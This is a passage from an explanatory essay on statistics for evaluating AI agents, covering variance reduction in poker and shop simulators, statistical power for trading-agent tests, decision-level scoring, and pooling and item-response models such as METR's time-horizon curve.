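Li and colleagues report that AIVAT reduces the variance about 30-fold in this benchmark, so 5,000 hands give the same precision as 150,000 hands without it. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, playing 150,000 would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each model and setting. But Provost and colleagues, who run the benchmark, claim a tenfold saving. Their published results allow a rough check, because raw and corrected results should differ more when AIVAT removes more variance. Across 15 language-model configurations, the gaps imply a reduction of about 24-fold. Without Claude Opus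 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had by far the largest gaps relative to their standard errors, the reduction is about eightfold. Tenfold is therefore the safer assumption for planning.

### A value function that proves anything

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the evaluator fixed the value function before seeing the cards. Kim and Sandholm violated this assumption on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every state that occurred or could have occurred in those hands, then adjusted the numbers to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, Pluribus and 13 humans, appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors between 2.5 and 11.3. This is impossible because poker players win only what others lose.

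Next they tuned value functions to favour a chosen conclusion. For each player, they used the same hands to "prove" a win with one value function and a loss with another. All 28 results had p-values below 10⁻⁶³.

An evaluator who chooses the value function after seeing the results can fit it to the luck of the sample, because the correction averages zero over all the cards that could have been dealt but not over the cards that were. Suppose each of the five shop runs contained a different chance event. The evaluator could then choose a separate value for each event and make every adjusted profit equal $10,000, which would give a standard error of zero. A value function with only a few adjustable numbers does less harm, but it still partly fits the luck of the sample.

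The remedy is to choose the value function in advance or fit it on other data. When data is scarce, the evaluator can split the hands into ten parts and correct each part with a function fitted to the other nine. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they regard the original Pluribus analysis as correct.

They also propose giving less weight to hands whose corrections are doubtful, which is possible when the value function's predictions come with uncertainty estimates. On the Pluribus data, this lowered the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. That figure overstates the benefit, because the unweighted correction was worse than no correction, which gave a standard error of 8.8. Compared with no correction, the saving is about 27%.

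Weighting can also bias the result. Suppose half of a shop's years are quiet, with easily predicted corrections and an average profit of $5,000, and the other half are eventful, with an average of $7,000. The true mean is $6,000. If quiet years get three times the weight, the weighted average is $5,500. Kim and Sandholm argue that under the assumptions of the models they used, weights and results should be unrelated, so the bias should be zero. For their main model the estimated bias was small, at 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands. For two others it was 8.0, more than the standard error of 7.4. Needing a quarter fewer hands does not justify a bias that large, so the weighted result should appear only next to the unweighted one.

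### Where the probabilities are known

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) notes that AIVAT can be used to evaluate any game. The evaluator needs a record of the chance events, their probabilities and some value estimate. A business simulator can supply the first two, since its program draws every customer and breakdown. If the probabilities are hard to extract from the code, the evaluator can instead save the state just before the event, draw the event again 20 times, and use the average value of the redraws in place of the exact expected value. The redraws come from the same distribution as the real event, so the correction still averages zero.

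Redrawing could also correct for the agent's randomness. A language model samples its words from known probabilities, but thousands of different texts can lead to the same stock order. The evaluator can avoid adding up all those probabilities by sampling the model's decision 20 times from a saved state and comparing the value of its actual choice with the average value of the samples. This requires 20 extra model calls per decision but no extra trading. It also requires a value function that distinguishes good orders from bad ones, which is much harder to build for a shop than for poker.

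The correction does not remove the benefit of preparation. If agent A stocks up before a possible festival and agent B doesn't, the festival is worth more to A, so A's average value before the event is already higher. Only the difference between that average and the value after the event counts as luck.

The possible saving depends on how much of the variance comes from events the evaluator can correct for. When most of the variance comes from the agents' own mistakes, as in *Vending-Bench*, correcting for the simulator's luck saves little, and so does sharing seeds.

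Live markets mostly don't qualify, because nobody knows the probability that a share price will rise tomorrow. An evaluator who assumes that the average change is zero will treat the long-run return on shares as luck. Every agent that owns shares will then look worse than it is, and the error will be twice as large for an agent that owns twice as many. Nobody knows the chance that a real customer will buy either, but the evaluator can randomly assign customers or shops to agents.

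### Measurements from before the experiment

Random assignment makes a control variate possible without any known probabilities. Companies that test changes to their websites call the method CUPED, short for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data". Suppose an evaluator has 126 real shops and assigns 63 at random to each agent. Last year's profits can't depend on which agent takes over this year. The two groups' averages for last year should therefore be equal apart from luck in the assignment, and the evaluator can subtract that luck without knowing what an average shop earns:

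**adjusted gap = this year's gap − c × last year's gap**

If profits vary equally in both years and the correlation between years is 0.7, the best c is 0.7. Suppose A's shops earn $1,200 more than B's this year, but also earned $300 more last year, before A managed them. The adjusted gap is $1,200 − 0.7 × $300 = $990. The variance is multiplied by the same factor as before, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so about 33 shops per agent would give the same precision as 63 without the adjustment.

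The measurement must come from before the agents start. If the evaluator adjusted for the number of customers in the first month, and the better agent had attracted more of them, the adjustment would remove part of that agent's advantage. The agents must also be assigned to shops at random. If the owners gave agent A their most promising shops, adjusting for last year's profits would remove only some of that head start.

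CUPED doesn't help with luck that arises after the earlier measurement. Last year's profit contains no information about this year's festival or a recession, and adjusting for it doesn't add a second market period to an evaluation that covers only one. The evaluator should also choose the earlier measurement in advance, since trying ten and keeping the one that gives the largest gap is a milder version of fitting the value function to the results.

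For a simulated shop, which has no previous year, the evaluator can create a substitute by running a simple fixed rule, such as "restock every Monday and never change prices", once in each simulated town. The rule's profit measures how easy it is to make money in that town, and neither agent can affect it. The substitute is useful when each agent runs in different towns, for instance because the older agent's results came from towns that the evaluator can no longer run. If both agents run in every town, pairing already removes most of the variation between towns.

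## Scoring the decisions inside a run

Pairing and control variates make the final total less noisy. An evaluator can also score the individual decisions inside a run. An agent that manages a shop for a year makes hundreds of decisions about orders and prices but produces only one profit figure. Decision-level scoring compares each decision with an alternative the agent could have chosen at that moment, then averages the differences.

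Trading agents are a hard test of this idea because luck dominates their results, but their decisions are easy to score. If an agent buys one company's shares, the evaluator can look up what every other company's shares did next. Scoring an agent that runs a shop would require a simulator to find out what a different order would have earned.

### How long a trading record must be

The usual score for a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return minus the return on a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. An agent that beats the risk-free investment by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual ratio of 1. *Notes on the Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2021) calls a true ratio of 1.65 very good.

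The ratio also determines how long it takes to show that the agent beats the risk-free rate. After T years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √T, so the average excess return lies about Sharpe ratio × √T standard errors above zero. As in the planning formula, 80% power requires 2.80 standard errors. Solving for T gives:

**years needed = 7.85 / Sharpe ratio²**

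That is 31 years for a ratio of 0.5, nearly eight years for a ratio of 1 and two years for a ratio of 2. Comparing two agents with true ratios of 1 and 0.5 takes about 63 years if their returns are independent, or about 13 years if they trade on the same days and their returns have a correlation of 0.8.

Recording returns daily doesn't shorten the wait. An annual ratio of 1 is a daily ratio of 1/√252, or 0.063, since a year has about 252 trading days. For that ratio the formula gives 1,978 days, which is again nearly eight years.

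The conversion from daily to annual ratios assumes that each day's return is independent of the last. If consecutive days' returns have a correlation of 0.1, an apparent annual ratio of 1 is really about 0.9, and the wait grows to 9.6 years. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the correction, but its summary of the formula reverses the direction of the effect. Under the formula, positive correlation makes the simple conversion overstate the ratio.

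A short trading record can produce a very high Sharpe ratio. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 6.47 for an agent that traded Tesla shares live for two months. Holding the shares over the same period gave 6.00, because Tesla rose by 47%. An annual ratio estimated from two months of data has a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference is weak evidence of skill. The agent also earned less than it would have by holding the shares, 41% compared with 47%.

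The standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio is uncertain too. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) ranked 12 trading strategies that made 12 decisions each on the same simulated price paths, first with instant, complete order fills and then with delayed and sometimes partial ones. In volatile markets, the agreement between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.70 for total return but only 0.21 for the Sharpe ratio. A changed fill can alter one or two returns, which barely affects the total but has a large effect on a standard deviation estimated from 12 numbers. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 0.21 runs from 0 to 0.52.

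### Published tests of trading agents

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of these, 75 contain a trading test, and the median length is 12 months among the 69 that report it. A one-year test has 80% power only if the true Sharpe ratio is at least 2.8. It would detect a ratio of 1 about 17% of the time.

Only 9% of the 75 papers report a result that corrects for the number of strategies tried. Without that correction, the winner's curse can make a strategy with no skill look good. Over one year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, so the best of 20 independent strategies with no skill has an average ratio of 1.87. The median is 2.0 in the 13 papers that give a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion. Another 31% of the papers report a number of trials without correcting for it, but more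 than half of those counts are repeated seeds of one strategy.

Zhang builds and sells research tools for this field, and so has a commercial interest in concluding that existing evidence is weak. Zhang limited how much this could influence the audit by fixing the papers, questions and predictions in advance, reporting that three of the five predictions failed, and releasing the data. Language models classified the papers, and a second pass over 18 of them gave different answers for about one paper in ten on the more subjective questions. The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

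### Market exposure and stock selection

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) scores both the totals and the decisions. The study covers 91 runs of six small to mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each run replays one of three periods in the US stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, or the rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and can buy or sell. It starts with $100,000 and can't borrow or bet on falling prices. Its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

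The returns of two runs of the same model in the same period with different seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. If returns are normally distributed, the average difference between seeds implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Confirming a gap of 8.7 points would then take about six runs per model, and confirming a gap of 2 points would take about 83. Even these runs would show only which model did better in that particular market. Repeating a run with the same seed on slightly different code changed the return by 5.4 points on average, so most of the noise probably comes from the models' sampling.

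Wang next separates what the agents earned by being in the market from what they earned by choosing stocks. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to fall by 5% when the market falls by 10%. Wang uses a regression to estimate each run's beta and its exposure to three investing styles, which favour small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha is the average return that beta and the style exposures don't explain.

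In 2022, all six models lost less than SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. SPY lost 18.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% on average. But Luna's beta was 0.29 because it kept much of its money in cash. Across all 91 runs, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a significant alpha.

One run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent's true alpha would need to be about 20 points a year to be detected in a single run with 80% power, so 91 non-significant results are weaker evidence than they seem. The average over all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is more informative. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, but these share only three markets, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

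### Nine thousand trades

Wang scores each of the 9,101 purchases and sales in the runs by how much the stock gained or lost relative to SPY over the next 1, 5 and 20 trading days. A purchase gets credit if the stock beats SPY, and a sale gets credit if the stock falls behind it. Over five days, the average score was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half the trades had positive scores.

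The stocks that the agents sold went on to beat SPY by 0.32% over five days, and Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. The choice of stocks weakens this conclusion, because the list contains the largest US companies of 2026, which had mostly done well to become so large. Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY. Over the three periods, the average stock on the list beat SPY by roughly 0.2% every five days. This accounts for more than half of the 0.32%, and for all of the 0.18% by which the stocks the agents bought beat SPY.

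A comparison with random choices avoids this problem. Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, kept the date and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents' actual scores fell on average at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected by chance in each group.

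The five models that traded regularly all consistently preferred stocks with positive news, but the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with performance over the next five days. When two of the models also traded without headlines, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. The headlines may therefore have added a few percentage points to returns, but not a large amount.

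Instructions affected how much stock the agents held more than which stocks they picked. In a separate test on nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain. The instruction lowered the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points, with no measurable effect on its return. Wang therefore advises developers to supply a tested strategy and use the agent to carry it out.

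### How many independent decisions there are

Suppose an agent's trades beat their alternatives by 0.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 4%. The skill per decision is the first number divided by the second, or 0.05. For N independent decisions:

**average edge in standard errors = skill per decision × √N**

Reaching 2.80 standard errors takes (2.80 / 0.05)² = 3,136 decisions. An agent that makes 100 decisions a year needs about 31 years, and one that makes 1,600 equally skilled decisions a year needs about two. Investors call this relationship the fundamental law of active management.

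Comparing each trade with an alternative reduces noise by subtracting market or sector movements that the choice of stock didn't cause. Splitting the total into individual trades doesn't add information by itself. If a year's return is the sum of 100 independent, equally sized trades, the trades together contain the same signal relative to the noise as the total. Individual scores do, however, let the evaluator estimate the noise from a single run, which isn't possible with only the total.

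Trades made on the same day are rarely independent. If their scores have a correlation of 0.2, the clustering formula gives 500 trades, ten on each of 50 days, an effective sample size of only 179.

Overlapping windows reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose an agent decides every five days whether to keep the same stock, and the evaluator scores each decision over the next 20 trading days. Each window shares 15 days with the next one. Over a year of 250 trading days, the 50 decisions provide about as much information as 12.5 independent ones, because only 12.5 non-overlapping windows fit into the year. Deciding every day would produce 250 scores but the same effective sample size.

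Wang's intervals account for both problems. The 91 runs made their 9,101 trades on only about 145 dates, and the interval for the average score implies a standard error of about 0.10%. If a single trade's score has a standard deviation of 4%, about 1,600 independent trades would give the same precision.

The gain over the pooled alphas is also smaller than the number of trades suggests. An average run contains 100 trades. If each moves a tenth of the portfolio, an uncertainty of ±0.2% per trade adds up to ±2 percentage points a year, compared with ±2.4 points for the average alpha.

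### News from the future

Scoring many decisions also makes small errors in the data more dangerous, because a slight unfair advantage in every trade can look like skill. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. Many tests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published at 16:05 seems available for a trade at the 16:00 close. Under that convention, the rule earned 0.32% per trade over 444 trades. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

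To look for such leaks, Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions in a market whose prices and headlines are random after a chosen day. Any change in what the agent saw up to that day indicates a leak. Wang tested this check on 48 planted leaks. With the chosen days at fixed points in the period, it missed 12 because the agents made no decisions on those days in 2026. It caught all 48 when Wang used decision days instead.

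A model may also have learned what happened in the test period from its training data. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, with no data to consult, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and with names and dates hidden. Luna's forecasts were no better with real names, but the agents held more stock. In Zhang's audit, 50 of the 51 papers whose test may overlap with the model's training data had no control for the overlap.

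### Plans that pay off only as a whole

The main objection to scoring decisions has three premises: a decision matters only through its effect on the final outcome, that effect can depend on the agent's other decisions, and a score computed by changing one decision at a time, over a short window, misses this dependence. If all three are true, an agent can have good decision scores and a bad outcome, or the reverse.

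The first premise is hard to dispute when the evaluator cares about profit. The shop illustrates the second. Suppose buying extra stock without advertising loses $100, advertising without extra stock loses $100, and doing both earns $500. If the evaluator scores each decision as if it were made alone, the two appear to lose $200 in total. If the agent has done both and the evaluator asks what would have happened without each one, removing either turns a $500 gain into a $100 loss, so each appears to be worth $600, for a total of $1,200. The evaluator can avoid both errors by scoring the two decisions as one plan, but this leaves fewer samples and requires knowing which decisions belong together.

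Wang's results support the third premise. In 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Replacing one stock with another from the same sector doesn't reveal this mistake, because the amount invested stays the same. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year by holding rising stocks for months. If a stock has a steady advantage over 120 trading days, a five-day score has only about a fifth of the signal-to-noise ratio of a score for the whole period.

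The objection therefore limits what decision scores can measure, but it doesn't show that these agents had skill the scores missed. Wang also replaced the stocks in each run's whole portfolio with random stocks from the same sectors, keeping the amounts and holding periods. The agents' actual returns fell at the 48th percentile of these random portfolios, so longer windows did not reveal skill at choosing stocks. The alphas, which partly reflect the timing of moves into and out of cash, were also negative on average.

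A simple average of decisions can also mislead because agents choose how often to act. Llama 3.2 3B made only one trade in some runs, and its five-day scores for those runs ranged from −9.50% to +4.75%. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 278 trades in one run. The average also gives a trade of 1% of the portfolio the same weight as a trade of 20%. An evaluator can weight trades by size, but a few large trades may then determine the result.

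### Partial credit

Benchmarks can give partial credit for each step of a task that an agent completes, as PaperBench does with its grading criteria. The average share of steps completed can be much higher than the share of tasks passed. If a task has 50 independent steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, it earns 95% of the points on average but finishes the whole task only about 8% of the time.

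Partial credit doesn't always make it easier to tell agents apart. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated network attack does, and that every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the run. The planning formula then gives the following numbers of runs per agent for 80% power.

| Success per step | Tasks passed | Average steps completed | Runs needed, using passes | Runs needed, using steps |
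|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% and 98% | 38% and 52% | 20.1 and 23.3 | 177 | 199 |
| 85% and 88% | 0.6% and 1.7% | 5.6 and 7.2 | about 1,370 | 281 |

When the agents pass about half the time, counting steps is slightly worse than counting passes, because the number of steps before a failure varies widely. When they almost never pass, counting steps reduces the number of runs needed by about 80%.

Partial credit depends on which steps the benchmark designer chooses to score. An agent may lose points for reaching the goal by a different route, or gain many by completing only the easy steps. A half-finished report can save a person time, but a software repair that passes nine of ten tests may be unusable. If only a finished task has value, an evaluator can use partial credit to compare agents that are far from passing, and switch to the pass rate once they begin to succeed.

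## Pooling evidence across tasks

An evaluator with only a few runs of one task often has results from many other tasks. Pooling uses those results to improve the estimate for the task in question. It assumes that results on one task help predict results on another, which is reasonable for two similar simulated towns but doubtful for a quick bug fix and a month of research.

### Five runs in one town

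Suppose agent A manages shops in many simulated towns and earns $6,000 on average. Its true mean profit varies between towns with a standard deviation of $400 (a variance of 160,000), and runs within a town vary with the usual standard deviation of $2,000. Five runs in one town, Northport, average $7,200.

The evaluator could accept the $7,200, although its standard error is $894, or ignore the five runs and expect $6,000, as elsewhere. Partial pooling is a weighted compromise:

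**estimate = overall average + weight × (task's own average − overall average)**

**weight = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run variance / n)**

Here the weight is 160,000 / (160,000 + 4,000,000 / 5), or about 0.17, and the estimate for Northport is $6,200. Across all towns, the typical error of these estimates is $365, compared with $894 for each town's own average and $400 for the overall average. The weight rises to 0.5 with 25 runs and 0.8 with 100. If the towns differed by $2,000 instead of $400, five runs would be enough to give a weight of 0.83.

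Pooling biases estimates for unusual towns toward the overall average. If A's true mean in Northport is $7,000, estimates from five runs will average about $6,170. The formula also assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect more profit in one town than in another. If Northport has twice the usual population, the evaluator should pool it with other large towns or include population in the model.

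The evaluator also has to estimate the between-task variance. With five runs in each of 20 towns, the town averages have a variance of about 960,000, of which 800,000 is due to luck. Subtracting that part gives the right between-task variance on average. But about a third of the time the result is zero or negative, and the evaluator would wrongly treat all the towns as identical.

Partial pooling improves the estimates for individual towns, but it doesn't make the average over all towns more precise. The same formula can correct the winner's curse among agents. In the earlier example with 20 agents, the top-scoring agent appeared to lead the average by $1,900 after five runs. Multiplying that lead by the weight, which is 0.24 here, gives about $460, the top scorer's true lead on average.

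### Ability and difficulty

Item response models, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests, pool in a similar way. They give each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on one scale:

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))**

A task's discrimination determines how sharply success rises with ability. If it is 1, an agent passes 50% of tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of tasks one unit easier and 95% of tasks three units easier. An agent that passes 73% of tasks with difficulty 0 therefore has an ability of 1. Another that passes 50% of tasks with difficulty 2 has an ability of 2, so it is the better agent despite its lower score.

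Some agents must attempt tasks from both sets. Otherwise the data can't show whether the second set is harder or the agents that attempted it are weaker. The model also assumes that one number describes an agent's ability, so that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. An agent that is good at mathematics and poor at web browsing breaks that assumption.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

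Forecasting benchmarks need such a correction because their questions keep changing. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the original design, the leaderboard ranks entrants by their plain average score. Every model has to answer every question, and the benchmark fills in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast for market questions and with 50% for dataset questions.

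A plain average of Brier scores compares agents fairly within one round, but it favors a November entrant over an October entrant if the November questions were easier. A difficulty-adjusted score models each Brier score as an agent effect plus a question effect, then subtracts the question effect. Karger and colleagues run a standard set of models in every round, and these models' scores can be used to put the rounds on a common scale.

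*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Murphy tested a new forecasting agent, BLF, on 200 ForecastBench questions from each of two rounds in 2025. The scores below use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so higher is better.

| Forecaster | October round | November round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
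| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | did not enter | – |
| Foresight-32B | did not enter | 69.3 | – |
| Crowd forecasts and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.9 |

Grok's score of 70.5 is 2.8 points below BLF's overall score but only 1.4 points below BLF's score on the same October questions, and the smaller gap is not significant. Foresight is 4.0 points below BLF's overall score and 5.6 points below BLF's score on the same questions.

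Estimating what Grok would have scored over both rounds is harder, because the result depends on which agent is used to correct for difficulty. BLF scored 1.4 points higher overall than in October, and adding that difference to Grok's October score gives 71.9, ahead of Cassi. Cassi scored 0.2 points lower overall than in October, and using that difference gives Grok 70.3, behind Cassi. The November questions were easier for BLF but about equally hard for Cassi. Some of this discrepancy is luck in a sample of 200 questions. Averaging over many agents would make the correction steadier, but it would still assume that Grok resembles them.

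Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 resolved forecasts, but the effective sample size is smaller because each question asks for forecasts of the same quantity at up to eight dates.

### Differences between questions and between models

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, measured how much of the variation in Brier scores comes from the questions. Seven language models each answered 40 questions from the forecasting site Manifold after reading a briefing written by another model. Differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance, and differences between models explained 0.5%. The rest came from random noise and from differences in which questions suited which model.

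These shares determine how many questions a comparison needs. The last two columns below show the results of the planning formula for a typical gap between two models in each panel.

| Questions | Share from questions | Share from models | Questions per model, separate sets | Questions needed, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 85.2% | 0.5% | about 1,560 | about 225 |
| ForecastBench | 77% | 3.2% | about 240 | about 49 |
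| ACLED (conflict events) | 61% | 7.5% | about 97 | about 33 |

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about 3 to 7. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the writer of the Manifold briefings didn't know the outcomes and the writer of the other briefings did. Seven models are also too few to reliably measure the share of variation due to the model when that share is small, as Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge. The models may have been more alike than usual because they all read the same briefing, which removed any difference in their skill at finding information. In a separate analysis of ForecastBench, Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in performance to question difficulty.

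### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, pools results across tasks of very different lengths. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents often finish the tasks much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade.

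METR first pays experts to attempt the tasks (one of the labour costs discussed earlier) and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no such times, it uses an estimate. Each agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task time / horizon)^slope)**

METR's time-horizon model is an item response model in which the time humans take on a task sets its difficulty, so the evaluator only has to estimate a horizon and a slope for each agent. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the families, the tasks within them and the attempts, and refits the curve each time.

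For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a nearly flat success curve with a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts 46% success on a 16-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. If the 50% horizon doubled to 24 hours, predicted success on a 12-hour task would rise only from 50% to 60%.

A benchmark needs many long tasks to detect a change that small. METR (2026) reports 228 tasks in its January release of version 1.1, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. Only five of these have measured human times. Repeating each task adds little information, because a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a stronger agent followed the same pattern on the 31 long tasks, its average success rate over six runs of each would have a standard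 error of about 8 points, nearly as large as the 10-point effect of doubling the horizon.

The curve combines these tasks with the rest of the suite, but the estimates remain uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 and the total from 170 to 228, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

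In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's original paper calls the time horizon easy to interpret but "not very data-efficient". The team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

### An agent that fails all long tasks

The curve assumes that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent passes 95% of 2-minute tasks, 90% of 8-minute tasks, 85% of half-hour tasks, 75% of 2-hour tasks and 60% of 8.5-hour tasks. It loses track of its work on anything much longer, so it fails every 34-hour task. With 40 tasks at each of the first five lengths, the fitted curve depends on how many 34-hour tasks the evaluator includes.

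| Number of 34-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon | Predicted success at 8.5 hours (actual 60%) | Predicted success at 34 hours (actual 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 hours | 61% | 45% |
| 5 | 13 hours | 56% | 38% |
| 40 | 5.3 hours | 41% | 19% |

When the data include no long tasks, the curve predicts that the agent will complete nearly half of the 34-hour tasks. Adding five failures on long tasks barely changes this prediction. Adding forty lowers the predictions for long tasks, but it also lowers the horizon to 5.3 hours, even though the agent passes most 8.5-hour tasks. More data can't fix this because the curve has the wrong shape.

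*How to game the METR plot* points to a possible real case in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes but failed all six tasks that were two to four hours long. With a slope of 0.6, the curve would predict about 35% success on such tasks. If each task is scored as pass or fail, six failures out of six would then happen about 8% of the time, so this may have been a collapse or bad luck. An evaluator should publish the observed success rate at each task length next to the curve, so that readers can see where the curve stops fitting.

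### What later checks changed

METR (2026) tested its own modelling assumptions in March, after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty had pulled the slope of every curve towards zero, making the curves too shallow and raising recent models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered these horizons by up to 20%.

Pulling the slopes towards their average would have been a sounder way to pool. When METR tried this, stronger pulling improved predictions for held-out task families, and using the same slope for all models gave the best predictions. This suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. A shared slope would lower the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8.

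Failures on very easy tasks also had a large effect. A curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost no failures on tasks of a few minutes, so a handful of such failures makes the fitted curve shallower and moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

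The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because overestimated times are more likely to end up among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Most of the alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizons of recent models but kept them within the published intervals. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

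The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, but leaves the time between doublings unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a re-analysis that allowed for uncertain human times and people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The re-analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, a pattern that could also change the doubling time.

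Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newest evaluations in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

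The time a task takes a person is an incomplete measure of how hard it is for an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Completion rates varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Some kinds of work may involve shorter tasks than others, but a curve based on length alone would hide these differences.

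Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Both ratios depend on several assumptions, because Naam predicts the benchmark horizons from a general capability index and adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards. Also, METR's human times come from people new to the task, who may need several times as long as an expert who knows the project. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to limit claims about time horizons to tasks like those in the benchmark.

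### Smaller sets of tasks

An item response model can also help an evaluator choose which tasks to run. The information a task provides about an agent's ability is p × (1 − p) × discrimination², where p is the agent's chance of passing. At equal discrimination, a task the agent passes half the time provides about five times as much information as one it passes 95% of the time. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 / √(total information), so 30 tasks with p = 0.5 and a discrimination of 1 give a standard error of 0.37 units. An evaluator would need about 158 tasks with p = 0.95 and the same discrimination to get the same standard error.

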